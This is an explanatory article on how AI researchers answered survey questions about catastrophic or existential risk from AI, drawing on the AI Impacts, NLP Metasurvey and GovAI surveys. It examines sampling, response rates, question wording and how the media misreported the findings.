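# What Different Groups of AI Researchers Think About the Risk of AI Catastrophe

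## Who has been surveyed, and what was asked

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Well-known researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts it at effectively zero. In May 2023, many leading figures in the field signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Public statements like these reveal little about the views of the many thousands of AI researchers who never comment publicly on AI's dangers, so surveys are needed to learn what they think.

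In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys, the earliest from 1972, in which people predicted when machines would match human abilities. Several recent ones also include questions about catastrophe, and most of the figures that newspapers quote come from a single survey.

### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, after similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. It was the largest survey of AI researchers that its organisers knew of. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, presented the results as a preprint in January 2024. The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

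The survey's sampling frame, or list of people to invite, was everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues. These were the conferences NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), AAAI (the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) and IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the organisers left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

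The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459, and the 2,778 replies give a response rate of 15%. Since 95% of respondents finished the survey, excluding those who stopped halfway would change the rate little. In other surveys, excluding them makes a larger difference. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 authors. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 completed it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started. Counting completed questionnaires would give 5.3%, and counting analysed responses would give 4.3%.

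### A median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%

The organisers gave each participant one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The most quoted begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", and goes on to include any disempowerment of humanity that would be as permanent and as severe. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. (That is fewer than half of the 2,778 because of the random assignment. On average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.)

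The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. The two can be far apart. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.4%, because the two highest answers contribute 120 of the 164 points in the total. The real answers are similarly lopsided. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 23 percentage points, which is more than the mean. Since nobody can answer below zero, that spread has to come from a tail of high answers.

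The median describes a typical respondent, while a minority who think a catastrophe quite likely raises the mean. The median is also sensitive to small changes in the answers. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of the people who answered this question gave 10% or more, so if another three or four in every hundred had written 10 instead of 5, the median would have doubled. The middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 percentage points, and the question included futures in which people survive but are left powerless. Headlines in January 2024 obscured both points by reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

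With 1,321 answers, chance alone would move the mean by only about 1.2 points either way, but that precision applies only to the kind of researcher who replies. A larger sample doesn't correct non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who don't. Nobody knows what the 85% who didn't reply would have said. If they had averaged 8%, the mean for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 8, or a little over 9%.

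In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint a letter they sent to the 100 most cited AI researchers for a much earlier survey. They wrote that the results would reflect the field's actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". No large survey since has come close to that.

Whether nonresponse biases a survey depends on why people don't respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many of them took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals like his bias the results because they stem from the opinions being surveyed. Mitchell, who was also invited, doesn't reply to strangers who ask her for more work. That doesn't bias the results by itself, but she suspects that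 people who get less e-mail, and so tend to be more junior, answer more often.

AI Impacts tried to reduce and measure the bias from who chose to respond. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid each participant $50 after a pilot in which payment clearly raised the response rate. Grace and colleagues also compared public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which is evidence against the survey having mostly attracted enthusiasts for the subject. These checks are better than most surveys offer, but the comparison with non-respondents covers only their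 backgrounds, so their opinions remain unknown.

People who chose to attend a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are an extreme case of self-selection. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked them a lightly adapted version of the same question. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 attendees they could track was in the 40 to 60% band. The comparison is loose, because most of these attendees were not AI researchers and they were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

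### How the wording moves the answer

In the 2023 survey, the way a question was put changed the answers, which is known as a framing effect. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years when the organisers named a probability and asked for the number of years, but within 34 years when the organisers named the number of years and asked for the probability.

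Answers to the extinction questions also varied with the wording, though less. One version covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That event is narrower than extinction from AI advances of any kind, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the 661 people who received this version gave higher answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, and chance would not readily explain the difference. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, produced a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Nearly all participants also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome again received a median of 5%, but the mean was only 9%, perhaps because having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes lowered the highest answers.

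Dietterich's complaint that respondents had to assume HLMI will be built applies to this five-way question, but not to the question whose mean answer was 16.2%.

The effect can be far larger outside the field. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether they first saw example odds of other rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less affected, but nobody has run that experiment on them in this series. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers accept that answers are sensitive to framing and say they therefore keep every version of a question from one survey to the next. This at least makes the series comparable over time. In 2022, the 149 people who answered the most quoted question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%.

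A newer wave exists, but its results do not seem to be out. In July 2025, forum user AlexChalk asked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In March 2026, Kestin and Soares were still using the 2023 figures as their benchmark for expert opinion. Those figures predate three years of very fast progress in AI and may no longer reflect the views of even the people surveyed.

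### Five kinds of question

Surveys that newspapers report under the same heading, as "what AI researchers think about the risk", measure at least five different things.

- A plausibility question concerns whether a catastrophe could happen, with no number attached. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause, this century, a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".
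- A probability question calls for a numerical chance of a stated outcome. The extinction question with the median of 5% is the standard example.
- A priority question concerns effort. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, and defined such research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems and not at improving their capabilities.
- A main-worry question makes people choose. O'Donovan and colleagues asked: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"
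- A question about pace concerns whether development should slow down. AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make people "most optimistic for humanity's future", with five options from much slower to much faster.

One person's answers to all five questions can be consistent even if they seem contradictory. A researcher may find a catastrophe plausible, put its chance at 2%, want more safety research, worry most about disinformation, and be content with the present pace. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, while 47% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Some of that 70% may have had ordinary failures in mind, since the definition of safety research covers far more than extinction.

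The outcome in the question also varies between surveys. A disaster on the scale of a nuclear war could leave most of humanity alive, and would then not be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. If researchers agree that such a disaster is plausible, we can infer little about how probable they think an existential catastrophe is.

### The main surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues describe three more surveys included in this comparison. Bao and colleagues surveyed people who had written articles on AI, asking about its risks and benefits. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members about the direction of the field, and the Pew Research Center compared people it called AI experts with the American public. A dash in the table marks a figure that O'Donovan and colleagues do not give.

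| Survey | Population | Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GovAI) | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 2019, with a corrected form in March 2020 | 524 | 20% | Probability, priority |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 wave | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 2022 | 738 | 17% | Probability, priority |
| Michael and colleagues | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 2022 | 327 | 5% of the target group | Plausibility |
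| Grace and colleagues, 2023 wave | Authors at six AI venues, 2022 | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability, priority, pace |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of arXiv papers in four AI categories, 2020 to 2024 | 2024 | 4,260 analysed | 7.6% (started) | Main worry, pace, risks against benefits |
| Bao and colleagues | Corresponding authors of AI articles | — (published 2025) | 2,352 | 8% | Risks against benefits |
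| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Its members | — | 475 | — | Risks against benefits, pursuit of AGI |
| Pew Research Center | "AI experts" | — (published 2025) | 1,013 | — | Effects on society, regulation |

The Forecasting Research Institute runs an expert panel called LEAP. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer probabilities for several large-scale harms, taken from the panel's ninth wave in May and June 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* lists economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters among the panel's members, alongside AI scientists. Because of this mix, the panel's forecasts don't measure what AI researchers think, though they may well be better than those of conference authors.

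The first two rows of the table cover overlapping groups of researchers. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew its sample from NeurIPS and ICML, the only two venues in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both the GovAI survey and the 2016 survey, and GovAI recontacted all 352 people who had answered the earlier one. GovAI mostly changed the questions. It defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which covers every task. Agreement between GovAI and AI Impacts is therefore evidence that a finding holds with different wording and a few years apart, but only within one community of machine learning authors. AI Impacts recruited from more venues in 2023, but its sample stayed close to that community. 58%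 of the respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions closely resembled those of the full sample. Evidence about other kinds of AI researcher has to come from the surveys with other sampling frames.

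## Is a catastrophe plausible? The 2022 survey of language researchers

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that works with human language, from machine translation to the large language models behind chatbots. Its researchers often submit papers to NeurIPS and ICML, so they overlap with the machine learning authors in the AI Impacts surveys, but they also have their own conferences under the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In May and June 2022, about five months before the release of ChatGPT, a team based mostly at New York University and the University of Washington ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked this community about 32 contested statements. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reported the results, first as a preprint (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) and then in a peer-reviewed version in July 2023 (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues,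 2023). One statement was about catastrophe, and 36% of the respondents who took a side on it agreed.

### A survey modelled on one of philosophers

Michael and colleagues modeled their survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers began in 2009. Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers to give their own views and to predict how other philosophers would answer. They suspected that the "received wisdom" in a field rests on what most people think most people think, which can be wrong. Michael and colleagues had the same worry about NLP. For example, a young researcher might avoid an important topic because they wrongly believe the community doesn't value it.

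The team chose statements that researchers were already debating and tested the wording on about 26 people. Noemi Dreksler, a co-author of the GovAI survey, gave early feedback, so the two projects were not fully independent.

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The team left out a neutral option and told people who were nearly neutral to pick the side they leaned towards. Anyone who couldn't choose could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little about it, or that they preferred not to say.

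### Who answered

The target group was the 6,323 people who, by the team's count, had co-authored at least two papers at the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years. The team put the questionnaire on a public website, opened it to anyone doing NLP research, and advertised it on Twitter, in Slack channels, on WeChat, in an e-mail to ACL members, and with flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They sent personal invitations only to 568 authors with eight or more recent papers, whereas AI Impacts and GovAI tried to write to everyone on their own lists. For each respondent, they gave $10 to a charity the respondent chose.

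Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target group, and all the percentages in both versions of the paper refer to them. They make up 5.2% of the target group. An ordinary response rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many people saw an advertisement and ignored it. The other 5,996 researchers in the group may have different views. If only 20% of them would have agreed with the catastrophe statement, the figure for the whole group would be 21%, not 36%. Even in a random sample of 327, a result of 36% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and this sample was far from random.

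Twitter probably shaped the sample a good deal. Of the respondents, 37% had heard about the survey there, and about three-quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP research. Michael and colleagues accept that this is likely to be a large source of bias, but say that results skewed towards Twitter users may still be useful, since much of the field's public discussion took place there. That makes the results useful for studying how researchers see one another, but less useful for learning what NLP researchers in general think about catastrophe. The sample also leaned towards university researchers and people in the United States, where 58% of respondents lived, compared with 35% of ACL members.

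Pollsters often correct for such imbalances by weighting. Residents of Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of ACL members, so a pollster might count each of them a little more than three times. Michael and colleagues decided against this. They had background figures only for ACL members, who are not the same people as their target group. With only about 26 respondents from the region, weighting would mostly have magnified noise. Those respondents may also have differed from colleagues in the region who didn't answer, so giving them more weight could have made the results worse. The decision seems sensible, but it means the 36% describes only the 327 people who responded.

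### What the statement allowed people to mean

Respondents had to agree or disagree with a statement that called it "plausible" that "decisions made by AI" or by machine learning "could" lead, "this century", to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Nearly every phrase in this statement can be read in more than one way.

The most troublesome word is "plausible". Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some people will take it to mean possible and others likely, and the difference matters a great deal when the outcome is a global catastrophe. The word "could" softens the statement further. A respondent who thinks the chance is one in a thousand and one who thinks it is one in two can both honestly agree.

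Some respondents also objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI", commenting that AI systems don't make decisions because whatever they do results from human choices about training data, design, testing and deployment. Someone who holds this view may reject the statement but still think that AI could easily contribute to a disaster. The phrase also seems to exclude people deliberately using AI as a weapon, whereas the most quoted AI Impacts question covers extinction from "future AI advances" however it happens.

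"This century" left 78 years. A researcher who expected nothing dangerous before 2080 could still agree.

The statement mentions nuclear war as a measure of harm, not as the cause, but some respondents pictured an actual nuclear war. Some of them found the idea ridiculous because nobody would ever give an AI system the "big red button". Others thought that even an AI system used only as a minor indicator could make a catastrophic mistake if international tension were high enough. For example, a warning system could mistake a flock of birds for missiles, and frightened commanders could launch in response. This could happen without an AI takeover or a machine with its own aims. People who agreed with the statement for this reason were worried about automation in military command, which is a serious matter but not the one that most readers of the 36% figure have in mind.

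Other respondents found the comparison with nuclear war far too strong and wrote that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That inference is reasonable for harm in general, but not for existential risk, which requires a worse outcome than nuclear war.

The 36% is also imprecise because it combines "agree" with "weakly agree", and the instructions steered undecided respondents toward the weak options. Weak agreement can make up most of such a total. For example, 30% of respondents accepted a statement predicting a collapse in NLP funding and jobs within ten years, but only 7% chose the full "agree". The percentages also leave out respondents who took no side. They made up less than 20% of respondents for every statement, so between 29% and 36% of all 327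 respondents, or about 94 to 118 people, found a catastrophe plausible.

Michael and colleagues also doubt that every answer was a considered belief. Respondents probably answered quickly, and may have replaced a hard question with an easier one, such as whether AI will soon make the world very strange. Some may have been signalling which camp they belonged to.

### Optimists who found a catastrophe plausible

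Answers to other statements give some idea of what respondents meant. 87% expected NLP research to have a positive effect on the world in future. Of these optimists, 32% also agreed with the catastrophe statement, compared with 60% of the people who weren't optimistic. Michael and colleagues report that 23% of respondents held both views. (Multiplying 87% by 32% gives 28%. The lower figure probably counts everybody, including people who took no side on one of the statements.)

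In the preprint, Michael and colleagues suggest that this group may think the potential benefits outweigh a threat to civilisation. In the peer-reviewed version they add a simpler explanation, that for many people "plausible" did not mean "likely". The simpler explanation is easier to believe, because few people would regard a disaster on the scale of nuclear war as likely and still call the net effect good. A third possible explanation is that the two statements cover different things. A researcher may expect translation and search tools to do good while fearing what machine learning will do in missile defence.

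The team ran a principal component analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to vary together. The catastrophe statement was among the five strongest entries in a set they labelled "Deep Learning Pessimism", and so were the views that research on explaining AI models is on the wrong track, that most published NLP work is of dubious scientific value, and that the field's future impact won't be good. The catastrophe statement was not among the top five in the set labelled "Concern about Fast Progress", where the strongest entries were that AGI matters and that recent work is bringing it closer. This is another sign that many of the people who agreed may have been thinking more of systems that work badly than of systems that work too well. It is weak evidence, because the pessimism set accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in the data, and people who found a catastrophe plausible were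 also somewhat more likely to agree with the statements about AGI.

### The statements about AGI, and how well respondents knew one another

At the end of each set of statements, respondents predicted what share of the target group would agree with each one. The catastrophe statement was in a set of four. Respondents chose from five bands, ranging from 0 to 20% up to 80 to 100%. To average the predictions, the team used the middle of each band, so "20 to 40%" counted as 30%.

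| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers should make it a significant priority to understand AGI, its benefits and its risks | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale machine learning models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
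| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

Some of the 58% in the first row may not have been worried about AGI, since the statement mentions benefits as well as risks, and people can want to understand something without fearing it. Respondents also had different meanings of AGI in mind. Michael and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined, because any definition would have drawn objections, and told respondents to use whichever meaning they thought the community should adopt. People who called AGI a priority were also more likely to agree with the second statement, with 74% of them considering recent work a significant step towards AGI, compared with 37% of the rest.

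Twenty-three percent of respondents thought a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible but didn't think AGI should be a priority.

Comparing the last two rows is more reliable than reading either number alone. Both statements use a form of "plausible" and concern this century, so how a respondent interprets the word should affect both answers in much the same way. Twice as many respondents agreed that the transformation was plausible as agreed that the catastrophe was.

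Respondents predicted the level of agreement with the catastrophe statement and the two AGI statements to within two percentage points, but underestimated agreement with the transformation statement by 16 points. Their largest error in the survey was on the claim that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in NLP. They expected 47% to agree, but only 17% did.

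So respondents in aggregate knew that belief in a plausible catastrophe was a minority view, and about how large the minority was. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Individual guesses were poor. When Michael and colleagues grouped people by confidence, even the best group was off by 18.5 points on average, and the completely confident group did worst, at 20.9 points. The average guesses also clustered near the middle of the scale, ranging only from 35% to 73% across all 32 statements, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. A statement with true agreement of 36% was therefore easier to get right than one with 17% or 89%. The "actual" figure is also only what the 327 respondents thought. If they came from the same part of Twitter, they may have predicted one another well without knowing much about the other 95% of the target group.

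Some researchers use such predictions to try to find the right answer to a question. Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec and others proposed in 2017, the best answer is the one that gets more support than people expected. The rule uses the fact that a well-informed minority often knows both the right answer and that most people will get it wrong. Here, it would favour the transformation statement but wouldn't help with the catastrophe statement, for which actual and predicted support were practically the same (36% and 37%). Michael and colleagues don't rely on the rule because it has a mixed record with predictions about the future.

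### From agreement to probability

An invented example shows how little a plausibility question reveals about probability. Suppose that we ask 100 researchers for the chance that AI decisions will cause a catastrophe of this size by 2100. Forty of them answer 0.5%, 24 answer 2%, 20 answer 5%, and 16 answer 20%. The median is 2%, since the 50th and 51st answers both fall in the group that answered 2%. The mean is

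0.40 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.16 × 20 = 4.88%, or about 4.9%.

Suppose we now ask the same people whether such a catastrophe is plausible. If they all use the word for anything with at least a 2% chance, 60 agree. With a threshold of 5%, 36 agree, and with 10%, only 16 do. The headline could therefore be that a clear majority of researchers think a catastrophe is plausible or that fewer than one in six do, even though their views about AI are the same in each case.

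Very different opinions can also produce the same 36%. With the threshold still at 5%, if 64 people put the chance at zero and 36 put it at exactly 5%, the mean is 1.8%. If the 64 put it just below 5% and the 36 are certain of disaster, the mean is about 39%. When a share *s* of people agree and everyone uses the same threshold *t*, the mean can lie anywhere between *s* × *t* and *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*. The median is slightly more constrained, since it must be below the threshold whenever fewer than half agree. But that is useful only if we know the threshold, and in the real survey we don't. Respondents surely used different thresholds, so two people who both thought the chance was 3% may have given opposite answers.

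Asking about plausibility is still useful, because many people who would refuse to put a probability on an unprecedented event will say whether they find it plausible. At least 94 of the 327 respondents found a catastrophe plausible, so it is unlikely that everyone in the field regarded such worries as science fiction in 2022.

### How "plausible" became "will"

The first news reports came soon after the preprint. In September 2022 the science website IFLScience published Felton (2022), *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*. The title refers to AI researchers in general, although the survey covered researchers in only one branch of AI.

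The results drew more attention in April 2023, when Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI included them in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual review of the field. Michael and colleagues had given each statement a short label for their charts, which respondents never saw, and the report printed only these labels. The catastrophe statement became "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", which omits "plausible" and "this century". The statement that understanding AGI's benefits and risks should be a priority became "AGI is an important concern", and a transformation that might take until 2100 became one that AI "could soon" bring about. The report also gave the number of respondents as 480, without explaining that the percentages came from 327 of them.

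Journalists then worked from the Index. In Fortune, *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) described the 36% as "warning" of catastrophe, which is too strong a word for someone who ticks "weakly agree" beside another person's sentence. The article also referred to "Stanford researchers surveyed", and Futurism, a technology news site, credited Stanford with conducting the survey, although Stanford had only reprinted it.

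On the same day as Bove's article, Fox News ran one by Koberg (2023), *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*. A prediction is a much stronger claim than a judgement of plausibility. But in the body of the article, Koberg misquoted the statement as "It is possible", which is weaker than the original, at least to readers who take "plausible" to mean "likely". The article did mention that more researchers had disagreed with the statement than agreed.

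The Jerusalem Post took the survey to be about nuclear catastrophe, and remarked that it didn't exactly explain how AI could lead to one. The survey mentioned nuclear war only as a measure of harm, though some respondents had made the same mistake. Futurism said the figure covered only cases in which an AI makes a choice on its own. That is close to the survey's literal wording, but some respondents were thinking of a faulty indicator and a human decision.

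The company Atlas VPN overstated the result the most. IT-Online and Electronic Specifier both published its summary of the Index under the headline *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*. Atlas VPN opens the summary by claiming that over a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI "will cause" a disaster on this scale before the end of the century. It contradicts this a few paragraphs later, when it gives the survey statement itself, again misquoting it with "possible".

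The numerical gap between the two claims is wide. If 36% of researchers believed that AI will cause such a catastrophe, meaning only that they thought it more likely than not, the mean probability would be above 18% even if everyone else answered zero. In the invented example, 36% also agree, but the mean is 4.9% and none of the 100 researchers puts the chance above 20%.

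## How probable is it, and does safety research deserve more effort? The GovAI surveys

Three years before the survey of language researchers, GovAI surveyed machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that the long-run impact of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 68% of those who answered wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The field can look relaxed or worried depending on which figure is quoted alone.

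### One questionnaire, two response rates

The GovAI team collected most of its answers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Because of a technical error, part of the sample never saw some of the questions, so the team sent out a corrected form in March 2020. The questionnaire took a median of 17 minutes and covered much more than catastrophe, and the results appear in three papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) deals with ethics and policy. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports where researchers would move for work. Zhang and colleagues published the forecasts in 2022.

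The team invited all 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, along with the 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes that earlier survey, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2015. Of these, 21% responded.

All three GovAI papers report 524 respondents, but their response rates differ. Zhang and colleagues divide 524 by the 2,652 conference authors and get 20%, while the other two papers divide it by 3,030 and get 17%. The larger total evidently includes the 352 people from the 2016 survey, but adding them to the 2,652 gives only 3,004, which leaves 26 people unexplained.

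The papers seem to disagree about whether the 524 respondents include the recontacted group. Zhang and colleagues list that group's 84 replies separately, as though they were additional, but Zwetsloot and colleagues say the 524 came from both groups. If Zwetsloot and colleagues are right, only 440 of the 2,652 conference authors replied, and their response rate was also about 17%. Either way, at least four in five of the people invited didn't reply.

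Zhang and colleagues compared the respondents with a random sample of 446 people who hadn't replied. Respondents were more likely to work in universities (80% vs. 68%) and to be PhD students (33% vs. 20%). The team saw no worrying bias in this, but they compared only backgrounds, as in the AI Impacts surveys.

### A 2% chance of the worst outcome

GovAI asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, as AI Impacts did in its 2023 survey. In total, 373 people answered, including some from the recontacted group. The question dates from the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts also used it in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The table gives the median answers and the score GovAI assigned to each outcome.

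| Long-run effect of HLMI | Score | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 2 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 1 | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | −2 | 5% | 2% | 5% |

The columns don't add up to 100%, because each median is the middle of a separate list of answers. In 2019 the mean for the worst outcome was 7%, more than three times the median, so here too a minority with high answers pulled the mean up. Eleven percent of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be overconfidence.

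The 2% is also conditional on HLMI being built. A respondent who gave that figure, but saw a 50% chance of HLMI ever being built and no comparable danger from less capable systems, would put the overall chance of disaster at 1%.

There are several reasons not to read the drop in the median between the first two columns, from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, as a fall in concern. One is that the newly contacted authors saw GovAI's less demanding definition of HLMI, and less capable machines may seem less dangerous. The recontacted people, who still saw the older definition, were slightly less optimistic than the newly contacted authors, but chance or other differences between the two groups could explain that gap.

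Comparing the same people's answers over time is a better test. Among the 68 people who answered the question in both years, the average outlook hardly changed, from 0.48 in 2016 to 0.47 in 2019 on the table's scoring scale.

The third reason is that the median for this question can change a lot with small differences in who replies. In 2022, AI Impacts found that 25% of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance and 48% gave it 10% or more, so the median fell among the remaining quarter or so. If the 2019 answers were distributed similarly, a small change in who replied could have moved the median from 5% to 2% even if opinion in the field had stayed the same. The mean fell proportionally less, from 9% to 7%, then rose to 14% in 2022 and returned to 9% in the larger 2023 survey.

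### What a score of 0.59 leaves out

Zhang and colleagues also condensed each person's five probabilities into one number. They multiplied each probability by the score for that outcome and added up the results. Someone who answered 20% extremely good, 40% on balance good, 23% neutral, 13% on balance bad and 4% extremely bad would get

0.20 × 2 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.23 × 0 − 0.13 × 1 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.59.

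Zhang and colleagues report the same figure, 0.59, for 2019. They describe it as roughly midway between neutral and "on balance good", and compare it with 0.52 for 2016. A gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve if nothing had changed, so they don't count it as a real difference. (The 0.59 is a median and the 0.52 is a mean, but the mean for 2019 was about 0.6, so this matters little.) The same calculation using the mean answers for 2022 gives 0.29, which is still positive but about half as high.

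A score like this shows fairly well whether people lean towards hope or fear, but almost nothing about how seriously they take the worst case. One researcher might give 59% to "on balance good" and 41% to "neutral", while another gives 64.75% to "extremely good" and 35.25% to "extremely bad". Both would score 0.59, although the first sees no danger and the second sees a more than one in three chance of something like extinction. An average over many people hides even more, because one person's high hopes can cancel another's fears.

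The scores are another problem. On this scale, extinction is twice as bad as an outcome that is "on balance bad", and a chance of flourishing makes up for an equal chance of extinction, a trade few people would accept. If extinction counted as −20 instead of −2, the mean answer of 7% would lower the average by a further 0.07 × 18 = 1.26 points, to about −0.65. The researchers would then look pessimistic, even though their probabilities were the same.

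### Two definitions of AI safety

GovAI described AI safety broadly, as work that makes AI more robust, easier to trust and more likely to do what its operator intends, and gave some examples. It then asked, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" Of the 284 people who answered, 68% chose "more" or "much more". The margin of error is about 5 points either way.

The team also asked respondents how familiar they were with AI safety. Only 3% said they had never heard of it before, while 15% said they were very familiar with it, meaning they had worked on it. Specialists wanting more money for their own field can't account for the result, because even if all of the 15% wanted a higher priority, most of the support must have come from people who had never worked on AI safety.

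In 2016 the comparable figure was 47%. (Grace and colleagues give 48% in the text of their paper, and AI Impacts later gave 49%.) *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the rise to 68% as significant growth, but warns that the change of definition may have caused it.

The warning is justified. The 2016 questionnaire, like the one AI Impacts used in 2023, counted only work aimed mainly at reducing risks and excluded any reduction that ordinary progress would bring anyway. One of its four examples was research on long-term existential risks. The others were making algorithms easier for people to interpret for the sake of safety, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI.

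Suppose a researcher works on image recognition for cars in heavy rain and finds talk of extinction silly. GovAI's definition counts this work as AI safety because it makes a system more robust. In 2016 the same researcher might have classed it as capability research and taken "AI safety" to mean something closer to science fiction. They could have answered "about the same" in 2016 and "more" in 2019 without changing their mind. If about a fifth of the field reasoned this way, the wording would explain the entire rise.

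Some of the rise in support that GovAI reported in 2019 may well have been real, because support also grew between 2016 and 2022 when the definition was the same. In 2022 AI Impacts reused the 2016 definition, and 69% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, 20 points more than in its own tally for 2016. The share who chose "more" was 35% both times, while the share who chose "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. Nobody used the old definition in 2019, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise GovAI reported was real.

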